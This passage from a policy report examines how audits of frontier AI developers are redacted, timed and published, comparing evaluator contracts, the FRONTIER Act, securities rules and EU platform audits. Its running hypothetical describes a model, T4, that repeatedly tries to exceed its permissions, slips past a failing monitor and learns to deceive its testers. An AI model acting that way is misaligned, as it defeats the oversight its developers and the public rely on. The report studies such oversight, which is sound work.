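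| Public summary | Tarnbrook writes that the auditor "suggested improvements to monitoring" |

Nobody has lied, but readers would not know that the monitoring fails half the time.

Contracts between developers and evaluators settle most questions of redaction, editorial control and timing. A survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists a range of arrangements. Some evaluators can publish without the company's approval once the model is released, while others must first let the company review and possibly redact the report. A company can also promise in advance to reprint an evaluator's report uncut, or it can review the report and then publish it itself.

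### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that as recently as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One person said that Anthropic's position in its talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by October 8.

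Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that returning evaluators control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

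The main allegation rests on unnamed sources, but the companies concede part of it in their replies. Anthropic keeps a veto over new evaluators, who have the least bargaining power, and a reader may not know which evaluators are new. OpenAI does not need to approve a whole report if it can decide which parts are confidential. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. How a contract defines "confidential" may therefore matter more than whether it mentions editorial control.

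The companies fear that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. One person said the measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators as they work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. Employees may speak less freely in front of an observing colleague, and results would be harder to compare because the same team could not test several developers' safeguards at the same time.

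Evaluators published their minimum conditions in an open letter in September. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The evaluators would benefit from these terms, but protection from retaliation also serves readers of their reports. An evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it even before the company asks for changes.

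Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic still would not make all its safety information public, because some could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

### OpenAI's terms with its assessors

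OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ considerably.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the restrictions on the assessor. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is due to spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce has editorial control of its report and takes no payment. But OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff, sees the report before release and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, although it will examine at least one. Under that term, Tarnbrook's auditor would have to delete every entry about T4 from the sample summary, including the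 model's 11 attempts to exceed its permissions.

Transluce can report what access it requested and whether OpenAI refused, and can state publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the unredacted findings, but its members are part of the organisation that Transluce is assessing.

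Apollo Research will send six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

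Apollo's terms on conversations are stricter. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for two days, Apollo would need either OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. This rule guards against publishing unverified claims, but it lets OpenAI delay or block the publication of facts that only its staff can supply.

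| Assessor | Subject | Terms that affect what the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | OpenAI's tests of model alignment | Editorial control, but nothing on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research | Attempts by models to subvert controls | Two public reports; staff conversations need attestation or independent evidence |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitoring | METR sets its priorities within the chosen run and the agreed access |
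| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the primary audience; Goodfire will also publish findings |

Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than auditing. Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism, while welcoming the extra help. METR's arrangement is closer to an audit, but Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

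OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-level" access, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In an NPR report republished by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that only two assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage employees from raising concerns about managers. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

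The auditor's right to describe the restrictions is the most useful part of these agreements because it lets readers see where evidence is missing, though it cannot replace that evidence. A law could give every auditor this right so that none has to negotiate for it.

### How outsiders edited their report on the Hugging Face attack

A short visit can restrict a report as much as a redaction can. For the investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI first planned a two-day visit for the researchers from METR and Redwood Research. According to Reuters, it grew to six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. If they had left after two days, they would have had to write their report without those transcripts.

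OpenAI redacted non-public information from the finished report. The researchers began with a redaction summary statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They said that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR (2026) also disclosed that the researchers had made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after comments from OpenAI.

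Some of those changes may have improved the report, since the company knows its own systems and can catch real mistakes. But readers cannot tell whether a change of "tone" removed an unfair adjective or weakened a warning, because they cannot compare the drafts. OpenAI also commented on the researchers' report before publication and drew on their investigation for its own. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report in advance or check its claims, though a reader of both reports could easily assume that they had.

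The researchers stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. They also admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgements in drafting, editing and redacting. A public list of redactions would not capture this influence, because it would omit anything the researchers chose not to write. Compulsory audits would ease the pressure, but a developer could still choose a more lenient auditor next time.

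### What developers may reasonably withhold

A public report should omit some details. Exact instructions for getting past a biological safeguard or the location of an unrepaired security flaw could help an attacker, and a training method that cost a company a billion dollars to develop is a legitimate trade secret.

But the same material may also show how dangerous a model is. A person with knowledge of past dealings with AI companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. If Tarnbrook's auditor found that T4 had learned to deceive its testers because of the way Tarnbrook rewarded it in training, a full explanation would reveal part of the training method. Even a failed experiment can qualify as a trade secret under US law, since a rival could save money by not repeating it.

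An auditor can usually separate the dangerous or valuable detail from the conclusion.

| Reason for withholding | Detail to remove | Fact to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | The questions that drew out help with a weapon | That the safeguard failed, how often, and how much skill it took |
| Security | The server and software flaw that expose the weights | That a route to the weights exists, how serious it is, and whether it is still open |
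| Trade secret | The reward formula used in training | That training encouraged deception, and in which models |
| Privacy | The name of an engineer who skipped a test | The engineer's role and the missed test |

Occasionally an audit's conclusion is itself dangerous to publish. If a developer has one public model and no quick way to repair it, announcing that an amateur can defeat its safeguards might prompt many people to try. This risk is a better reason to delay publication briefly than to withhold the conclusion permanently.

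An opinion piece in the Financial Express proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide such cases. Companies could challenge errors and supply more evidence, but they would not control the conclusions. The published report would record any remaining disagreement. This is a sensible division, though somebody would have to choose and pay the reviewer.

### Redaction rules in securities and AI law

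Securities law has a simpler test for redacting contracts that a company files as exhibits to its reports. Since 2019, a company has been able to redact a term without asking the SEC first if the term is not material and is of a type the company treats as private. A toolmaker could redact the price it pays for steel if that price was not material, but not a clause that let its only supplier cancel at a month's notice, because investors would care about that. The company must mark each redaction and state on the exhibit's first page why it left information out.

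The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent bar on removing material facts. The table compares the SEC's rule with the two redaction rules in the U.S. House of Representatives text.

| | SEC rule for contracts | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | Immaterial and of a type the company keeps private | Trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with another law | Trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or privacy, and only as far as reasonably necessary |
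| Written justification | A standard statement | The character of the redaction and the reason for it | The character of the redaction and the reason for it |
| Official review | SEC staff can ask for the full text and the company's reasons | No set procedure, but the Under Secretary may create one | The Under Secretary reviews a disputed redaction within 30 days |
| Exemption from public records requests | The company can request confidential treatment of what it sends the staff | None specific to the audit report | Reports, summaries and supporting materials given to the Under Secretary |

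The words "risk-prevention mechanisms" could cover much of a safety audit. The failed monitor at Tarnbrook is one such mechanism, so Tarnbrook could argue that publishing the monitor's failure rate would expose it to attack. A regulator could answer this argument more easily under the IVO rule, because redacting the rate may not be "reasonably necessary" if the company can redact the method of attack instead. Section 4(f), which governs the compliance audit, does not limit redactions to those that are reasonably necessary.

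Section 10(g) of the Illinois Act also requires developers to explain redactions and keep the original text. California's SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. California's list does not include risk-prevention mechanisms. Congress could drop them from the federal list, because the other grounds cover details that would help an attacker.

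Only the US Attorney General, a participating state attorney general or the Under Secretary can request a federal review of a disputed redaction. The Under Secretary decides, after reading the full report in private if necessary. Customers and journalists cannot request a review, and neither can the auditor, who knows best what the developer removed. The exemption from federal records requests also rules out the method campaigners used to obtain redacted copies of Facebook's privacy assessments. That exemption doesn't extend to state records laws, so access to a state attorney general's copy would depend on the law of that state.

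### Who receives the full text

The federal bill has overlapping instructions about who sees an unredacted compliance audit. Under section 4(c), the developer sends a redacted copy to the Under Secretary, the Attorney General and participating state attorneys general. If the first two ask for access, section 4(c) again gives them the redacted version. But under section 4(f), a developer that redacts anything it publishes under section 4 must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

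The most natural reading is that the Under Secretary gets both the redacted and unredacted copies. A developer might argue that the specific rule for audits overrides the general rule for publications, and send only the redacted copy. Under either reading, these provisions give the Attorney General no right to see the passages most likely to prove that a developer broke its own framework, even though the Attorney General can sue the developer for doing so.

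| Recipient | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full | Full |
| Under Secretary | Full under section 4(f), though section 4(c) provides only a redacted copy | Full, directly from the IVO |
| US Attorney General | Redacted | Full on request, under section 5(n) |
| Participating state attorneys general | Redacted | Unclear |
| Public | Redacted | Redacted |

The IVO rules are better because the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the government has the original before the developer redacts anything. Section 5(n) also gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General the supporting materials on request. It is unclear whether the states get the full report, because section 5(j) provides them with a redacted copy, while section 5(k) lets them opt in to receive the IVO's reports, apparently in full. Congress could fix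 most of this by applying section 5(n) to both kinds of report and naming the state officials it covers.

### What a redaction log should show

A black bar shows that something is missing but not whether it matters. The bill's required description of a redaction's character and justification could be as brief as "commercially sensitive information". A redaction log would replace this with a fixed set of entries, published with the report. Tarnbrook's log might contain this one:

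| Entry | Finding 3 |
|---|---|
| Amount removed | Two sentences and one diagram |
| Kind of information | The steps by which T4 avoided the monitor |
| Ground | Cybersecurity; the flaw is still open |
| Request and response | Tarnbrook asked to remove the steps and the failure rate; the auditor agreed to remove only the steps |
| Effect | The conclusion is unchanged, but readers cannot repeat the test |
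| Holders of the full text | Tarnbrook's board and the regulator |
| Next review | March 31, 2029, or when Tarnbrook repairs the flaw, if sooner |

The auditor should write the log entry on each redaction's effect, since the developer has a reason to call every redaction unimportant. If the auditor and developer cannot agree, the log should include both views. The auditor should also state whether the redactions together prevent readers from judging the overall opinion, because several cuts to the same finding can remove everything useful even if each is harmless alone.

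Some parts of a report should never be redacted, including the opinion, the assurance level, any refusal to give the auditor access, and the existence and severity of each finding. This would bring the AI rule closer to the SEC's, because the developer could remove evidence but not the material result.

Comments on wording need separate treatment. The auditor could give the regulator the first complete draft and a list of changes the developer requested, so that the regulator could check whether, for example, "serious" became "notable" for a good reason. Publishing every draft would discourage frank discussion and could reveal the hazardous details that the redactions were meant to hide. Under section 3(e) of the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary may set the format of reports and the standard for justifying redactions, so at least the public log might not need a further law.

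### Annual reports arrive late

Even an accurate annual audit can come out too late to help anyone choose a model. Tarnbrook approved T3 on March 4, 2028. If its auditor finished the 2028 audit on March 31, 2029, and Tarnbrook took the 30 days the federal bill allows, readers would see the result on April 30, nearly 14 months after the approval. Tarnbrook would probably have released several newer models by then.

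The delay could be longer, because the 30 days run from the day the developer receives the report and section 4(c) sets no date by which the auditor must finish. If Tarnbrook and its auditor spent six months arguing over a draft, the 30 days would not have begun. A listed company cannot gain time this way, because its filing deadline runs from the end of its financial year. An AI law could similarly require publication within, say, 120 days of the end of the audited period, with any unresolved dispute noted in the report.

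Testing a model just before release does not solve the problem either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

Developers also want time to fix what auditors find before it is published. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include this, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is reasonable for an unfixed security flaw, and software researchers often give companies 90 days to fix one. But delaying disclosure of a skipped test or an overruled safety committee makes little sense, since nobody can use those facts to attack the model. Even for a security flaw, the auditor could publish the grade and the repair deadline immediately and add the details later.

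The six-monthly IVO assessments would be more timely, since the developer has to publish within 30 days of receiving each report. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will fix, and the IVO has seven more to judge whether those plans are adequate, so its opinion arrives by day 21. Congress could require the developer to include that opinion in the public summary without moving the 30-day deadline.

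### News that cannot wait for the next report

Listed companies must disclose some events between regular reports by filing Form 8-K, usually within four business days.

| Event | Listed company | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | Public notice within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material | Confidential report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours |
| An earlier conclusion no longer holds | Public notice within four business days | IVO tells the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days |
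| The auditor leaves | Public notice within four business days | No public notice required by section 4 or 5 |

The federal bill would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the government, starting when it has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. Others would be informed later, through the Under Secretary's annual report to Congress and the President. That report would contain only anonymised totals, so a customer could not learn from it which developer had lost control of a model.

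The SEC's rule on cyber incidents offers a compromise. A company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect, but may leave out technical details that would hinder its response. It can delay disclosure if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. A similar rule for AI would let an official, rather than the company that had the incident, decide whether to delay disclosure.

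When a company concludes that investors should no longer rely on its published accounts, it must say so on Form 8-K and identify the accounts. Its auditor can also start this process. If the auditor learns of facts that would have changed an earlier opinion, and the company refuses to tell investors, the PCAOB's standards require the auditor to notify regulators and people known to be relying on the opinion.

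An IVO's supplemental report serves the same purpose, but the public may wait months for it. Suppose an IVO finds Tarnbrook's safeguards acceptable on January 1, 2029, and decides on February 10 that this finding is no longer valid. The IVO then has seven days to inform the government and Tarnbrook. If the next regular report is due on July 1 and Tarnbrook publishes it on July 31, customers could keep relying on the finding for 171 days after the IVO's decision. The IVO must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, for a possible emergency order, but many serious problems would not qualify.

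A two-sentence public notice could name the conclusion the IVO had withdrawn and the models that conclusion covered. The technical reason could follow once the weakness is fixed. Even a notice this short might encourage attackers to look for the weakness, so an official could again have a limited power to delay it. The developer should also have to put the notice beside the original summary on its website, where customers are most likely to find the old conclusion.

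A change of auditor can be a warning too. On Form 8-K, the company must disclose whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, any adverse, qualified or disclaimed opinion in the past two years, and any important disagreement over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit. It must also ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with this account, and file the letter publicly. If the toolmaker blamed the change on fees when the auditor had objected to how the company valued its unsold tools, the auditor could use the letter to correct the record.

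AI developers have more ways to force an auditor out, because they control access to the models as well as the fee. A similar notice should therefore cover disputes over access, staffing and redactions, and apply when a developer ends an evaluation early or declines to renew a contract. The law would also have to override any confidentiality clause that prevented the former auditor from responding.

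## When published audits become a formality

A published audit is a formality when the company has met every legal duty but readers still cannot act on the result. This can happen even if every sentence in the report is true. A clean report that changes nobody's mind may still be useful, as long as readers would have noticed if the findings had been bad. The report is of no use to them if it would have looked much the same whatever the auditor had found.

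Tarnbrook could end up with such a report for several reasons.

| Cause | What the reader gets |
|---|---|
| Vague criteria | "Safeguards are appropriate", by Tarnbrook's own definition of "appropriate" |
| Copied wording | Last year's paragraph on monitoring, although the monitor now misses half of T4's attempts to exceed its permissions |
| An auditor who depends on the client | "Opportunities for improvement" in place of "serious failure" |
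| Readers without power | A plain account of a failure that Tarnbrook has left unrepaired for three years |
| Penalties for candour | Nothing, because Tarnbrook's lawyers advised staff not to look |

Defining "appropriate" precisely would help readers judge the safeguards, but it would not make Tarnbrook repair them, so each cause needs its own remedy.

### Audits as ritual

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made the general argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). He was writing mainly about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors there often could not judge the work itself. An accountant cannot tell whether a surgeon operated well, so the accountant checks whether the hospital has a system for monitoring its surgeons, and the hospital has to produce records for the accountant to check.

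Power thought audits could fail in two ways. In *decoupling*, a few staff produce paperwork for the auditors while everybody else carries on as before. In *colonisation*, the audit makes the work itself worse, because staff concentrate on whatever leaves a good record. A frontier developer could have both problems. Its compliance team might keep complete minutes of a safety committee that engineers ignore, while its testers run standard tests that are easy to document instead of searching for unfamiliar dangers.

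Power observed that people tend to respond to a failed audit by demanding more auditing, without asking what the audit could have shown. In his book he interprets a trend but does not measure how many audits are formalities. The best measurements come from finance.

### What investors learned from longer audit reports

From 2013, the United Kingdom required auditors of large listed companies to describe in their reports the main risks of material misstatement and how they had dealt with them. The United States later introduced a similar requirement to report critical audit matters.

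In *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom*, Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018) compared companies that had to switch to longer auditor's reports with companies that kept the old format, over four years around the change. They found no evidence that the longer reports significantly affected investors' reactions to them, audit costs or audit quality.

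Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson then tested three possible reasons for the lack of reaction. The evidence supported the explanation that investors had already learned about the risks elsewhere. The researchers found no delayed response over longer periods, as they would have if investors had been slow to respond. They also found that the risks auditors wrote about were related to what the companies were worth, which ruled out the explanation that the risks were irrelevant.

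If so, auditors should have more to tell investors about obscure companies. In 2017, the UK extended the rule to companies on the Alternative Investment Market, a London market for smaller businesses. *The consequences of expanded audit reports for small and risky companies* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect. An early version, *Consequences of the expanded audit report for small and high-risk companies*, reported only a marginal rise in trading when annual reports came out, and even that result was fragile.

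Copied wording may be part of the problem. *Auditor Materiality in Expanded Audit Reports* (Dwyer, 2022) cites a study of more than 3,000 Australian audit reports in which 70% of companies disclosed the same key audit matters, the Australian term for these risks. Some repetition is natural, since most companies have to estimate the value of something. But *Consequences of the Adoption of the Expanded Auditor’s Report* (Liao, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2022) also found support in Hong Kong for the complaint that the longer reports contain little company-specific information. Miguel Minutti-Meza, who worked on several of these studies, calls the reports "a promise that is yet to be fulfilled" in ICAEW's *Extended audit reports*.

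The UK's audit regulator, the FRC, was more positive. In *Extended auditor's reports* (2016), it reviewed 278 reports from the second year and welcomed more specific descriptions of risk and clearer accounts of what auditors had found. But it was reviewing its own reform, and investors may already know what a well-written description contains.

Reid and colleagues found a different benefit after the UK change. Companies' "abnormal accruals" fell. These are the part of reported profit that has not yet arrived as cash and that the company's ordinary business does not explain. A high figure can be a sign of manipulation. Fewer companies just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, and share prices responded more strongly to earnings. Audit fees did not change significantly. Managers may have become more careful because they knew the auditor would have to describe the difficult parts of the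 accounts in public.

The two sets of results are partly compatible, because a report can discipline the company it covers without telling readers anything new. But they conflict over quality, where Gutierrez and colleagues found no significant change. The case for a disciplining effect is therefore promising but unsettled.

The disappointing results on investors may not fully apply to AI. Analysts, journalists and audited figures keep investors informed about large listed companies, whereas outsiders know very little about a model that only a developer's staff use. An AI auditor can therefore tell readers more that is new to them, but only if the summary contains specific findings.

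### Weaknesses reported too late

Companies must disclose material weaknesses in their financial controls. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later corrected their accounts and could be shown to have had weak controls when they made the original errors. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness at the time. In most of the other cases, managers and auditors had told investors that the controls were effective. The share that reported a weakness fell over the study period.

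The 32.4% covers only weaknesses that led to a correction, so it does not apply to companies in general. It still shows that an annual, audited statement about controls often failed in the cases where investors most needed it. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed to raise money, were large, or paid their auditor more for non-audit work. They were more likely to report one if they had recently changed auditors or managers. These are associations, but they fit the idea that incentives affect what auditors and managers find or admit.

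Companies that reported weak controls before correcting their accounts also seem to have fared worse afterwards. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) compared 659 companies that corrected their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to the American Accounting Association, 134 had reported control weaknesses beforehand and 525 had not, although 314 of those 525 admitted to weaknesses when they made the correction. So about 30% of the 448 companies known to have had weak controls had reported them beforehand.

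Rice and colleagues found that companies that had given a warning were more likely to face class action lawsuits and to lose their managers and auditors. They found similar but weaker evidence for SEC penalties. Their explanation is that managers who have disclosed a weakness cannot later claim they knew nothing about it. The companies that gave a warning may also have had worse problems, which would have led to more lawsuits with or without the warning. Either way, a manager who looked at these outcomes would see little benefit in disclosing a weakness.

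### Changes that readers overlook

Even repetitive reports can contain useful information where the wording changes. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) compared US companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' earlier reports. Companies that changed their wording a lot tended to have lower profits and share returns later, and were more likely to go bankrupt. Buying shares in companies that changed their wording little and betting against those that changed it a lot could have earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard models of risk would predict, before trading costs.

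Share prices hardly moved when the altered reports came out. The information was public, but most investors apparently did not compare the new text with the old. In the British case, by contrast, investors already knew what the auditors told them. *Lazy Prices* covers text written by managers, so it does not show that changes in auditors' wording are equally informative.

One of the measures in the study, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words two texts share by the number of different words in both together. Suppose Tarnbrook wrote "experts review all changes to training systems" last year and replaces "all" with "some" this year. The two sentences share six words out of eight:

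6 ÷ 8 = 75%

If the summary contains 500 different words and nothing else changes, and neither "all" nor "some" appears anywhere else, the similarity of the whole document is:

499 ÷ 501 ≈ 99.6%

A similarity score can help a regulator choose which reports to read, but it would miss a change from "all" to "some". Readers need a marked copy that shows which words were deleted and added. The auditor should probably prepare it, because Zhu found that developers often fail to identify material changes to their own frameworks.

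### Audits of online platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced the most evidence on published audits of technology companies. Under Article 37, an online platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year. For each legal duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. Delegated Regulation 2024/436 requires the auditor to state the criteria and methods. For any conclusion other than positive, the auditor should recommend measures and a timetable where applicable, according to Google's follow-up report. The company then publishes the audit and its response to the recommendations.

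These audits will soon apply to a frontier developer. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties this brings. They cover a much broader set of risks than catastrophic risk, including illegal content and harm to minors.

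The figures for the first two rounds come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG carries out some of these audits itself.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

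Readers learn very little from the overall opinion. One failed duty is normally enough to make it negative, so a service that breaks a single rule gets the same result as one that breaks twenty. Auditors also apply it inconsistently. In 2025, X's auditor reached no negative conclusion on any duty but gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of Commission investigations into X, whereas the auditor of Facebook and Instagram responded to the same problem by giving no overall opinion.

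The figures for individual duties suggest that compliance improved. But the three percentages add up to 100, so they appear to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. A company's record could therefore look better if its auditor stopped judging the hardest ones.

In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed the third-round reports published by December 1, 2026, when the round was still incomplete. They found the reports long, legalistic and hard to understand, and built a searchable library of them for use with AI assistants.

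#### Criteria from the client

Many auditors in the first round of DSA audits did not decide what the law required. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that when Ernst & Young (EY) audited Facebook, it copied the text of each legal duty under the heading "audit criteria" and added Facebook's definitions of unclear terms. EY had agreed in its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, not to interpret the law. If Facebook defines "promptly" and EY checks Facebook against that definition, a reader learns only whether Facebook met its own standard.

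Auditors also tested little. EY inspected a submission to confirm that Facebook sent a receipt when someone reported illegal content, but Holznagel could not tell whether EY had tried different routes or kinds of report. In its YouTube audit, EY gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms, which leaves out much of what a reader would want to know about a service that recommends videos by algorithm. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their audits.

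Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on rules about recommendations, minors and targeted advertising. They found inconsistent methods and too little technical depth. They blame an approach borrowed from financial auditing, in which the auditor confirms that a control exists at one moment and assumes it will keep working. They also cite research on TikTok accounts that had never commented on anything. TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed these accounts by saying that the user had commented on similar videos. An auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations would have repeated these false explanations.

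The audits revealed more when a duty was concrete. In 2025, 43% of audits had a negative conclusion on the duty to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the service decided and how to challenge the decision. Only 5% had a negative conclusion on the much vaguer duty to identify and assess systemic risks, and 18% had no conclusion on it. An auditor can check a notice against a clear list but has no such list for a risk assessment, though services may really be worse at sending notices than at assessing risks. Auditors of AI developers are likely to have the same difficulty, since Chaudhury could directly verify only 21% of developers' claims.

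Even the weak audits disclosed a few useful facts. Readers learned that Facebook treats someone as a frequent offender after seven violations in a year, and then blocks the account for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, and he could say so only because the definition was public.

#### Investigations and a change of auditor

EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook because the Commission was already investigating them. Readers therefore got no opinion on the subjects where a regulator had already seen signs of trouble. EY argued that the Commission might hold evidence that EY had not seen. The European Contact Group, an auditors' industry group, had recommended giving no conclusion in such cases. Holznagel finds no legal basis for this, and Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that auditors fear liability if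 the Commission later contradicts them.

One of those subjects was how people report illegal content. Meta later agreed to cut the process from between 11 and 20 clicks to no more than two, according to Punto Informatico's *DSA*. EY could have counted the clicks regardless of what evidence the Commission had.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, instead gave conclusions on duties under investigation. It was the only auditor in the first round to find that a service had failed in its duties on systemic risk. For example, X had claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but did not produce it. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI.

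X then hired BDO, a member of the industry group, and BDO gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating. This does not prove that X chose BDO to avoid those conclusions, and EU law requires companies to change auditors periodically in some other fields. But the second audit did not follow up on the serious findings of the first, so readers could not tell whether X had fixed the problems. X and AliExpress were the only services that changed auditors.

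This result is the opposite of what Rice and Weber found in finance, where companies that had recently changed auditors reported more weaknesses. A new auditor may look harder or be more accommodating, depending on who chooses it and why. AI evaluators are now trying to negotiate full editorial control with developers, but that control would not help if the developer could replace a critical evaluator the following year.

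The required follow-up can also be empty. BDO gave X a positive conclusion with comments on the company's duty to tell users about independent bodies that settle disputes. X wrote in its *BDO audit implementation report* (2025) that the auditor had recommended no measures because X already had a process in place.

#### What happened after the reports

Some companies did not act on serious findings. In 2026, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, after the company again refused to verify users' ages across its site. Pornhub argued that verification would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. FTI had done its job, but neither it nor the parents who might read its report could make the company change.

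The companies' own risk reports have also changed little. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil society organisations Liberties and EPD, compared what platforms wrote about elections in the first two years and found no substantive development. According to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*, the Commission said in its preliminary findings on fraudulent advertising that Meta had acknowledged the risk in four annual reports that barely changed. Meta rejects the findings and says it has removed more than 159 million scam advertisements since last year.

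The Commission has power over these companies, and it reads what they publish. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the Commission and national regulators searched the first year's reports for recurring risks. By KPMG's count in January 2026, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information under the DSA and opened 15 investigations. Three of the investigations had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a €120 million fine for X. The Commission has since fined Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million.

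The Commission bases these decisions on its own legal findings, so they are not evidence that the audits worked. Temu had not published its audit by December 2025. In May 2026, the Commission fined Temu for an inadequate risk assessment. It then accepted a plan that requires Temu to measure whether its safeguards work and produce an extra assessment within four months, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*. The Commission got a more useful document by rejecting the original risk assessment and setting a deadline for a new one.

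### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has the opposite problem to the DSA, since the required document is short and numerical but hardly anyone publishes it. Before using automated hiring software, an employer must publish a summary of a bias audit from the past year. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected group. If the software selects 40% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is:

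24% ÷ 40% = 0.6

The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the software, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

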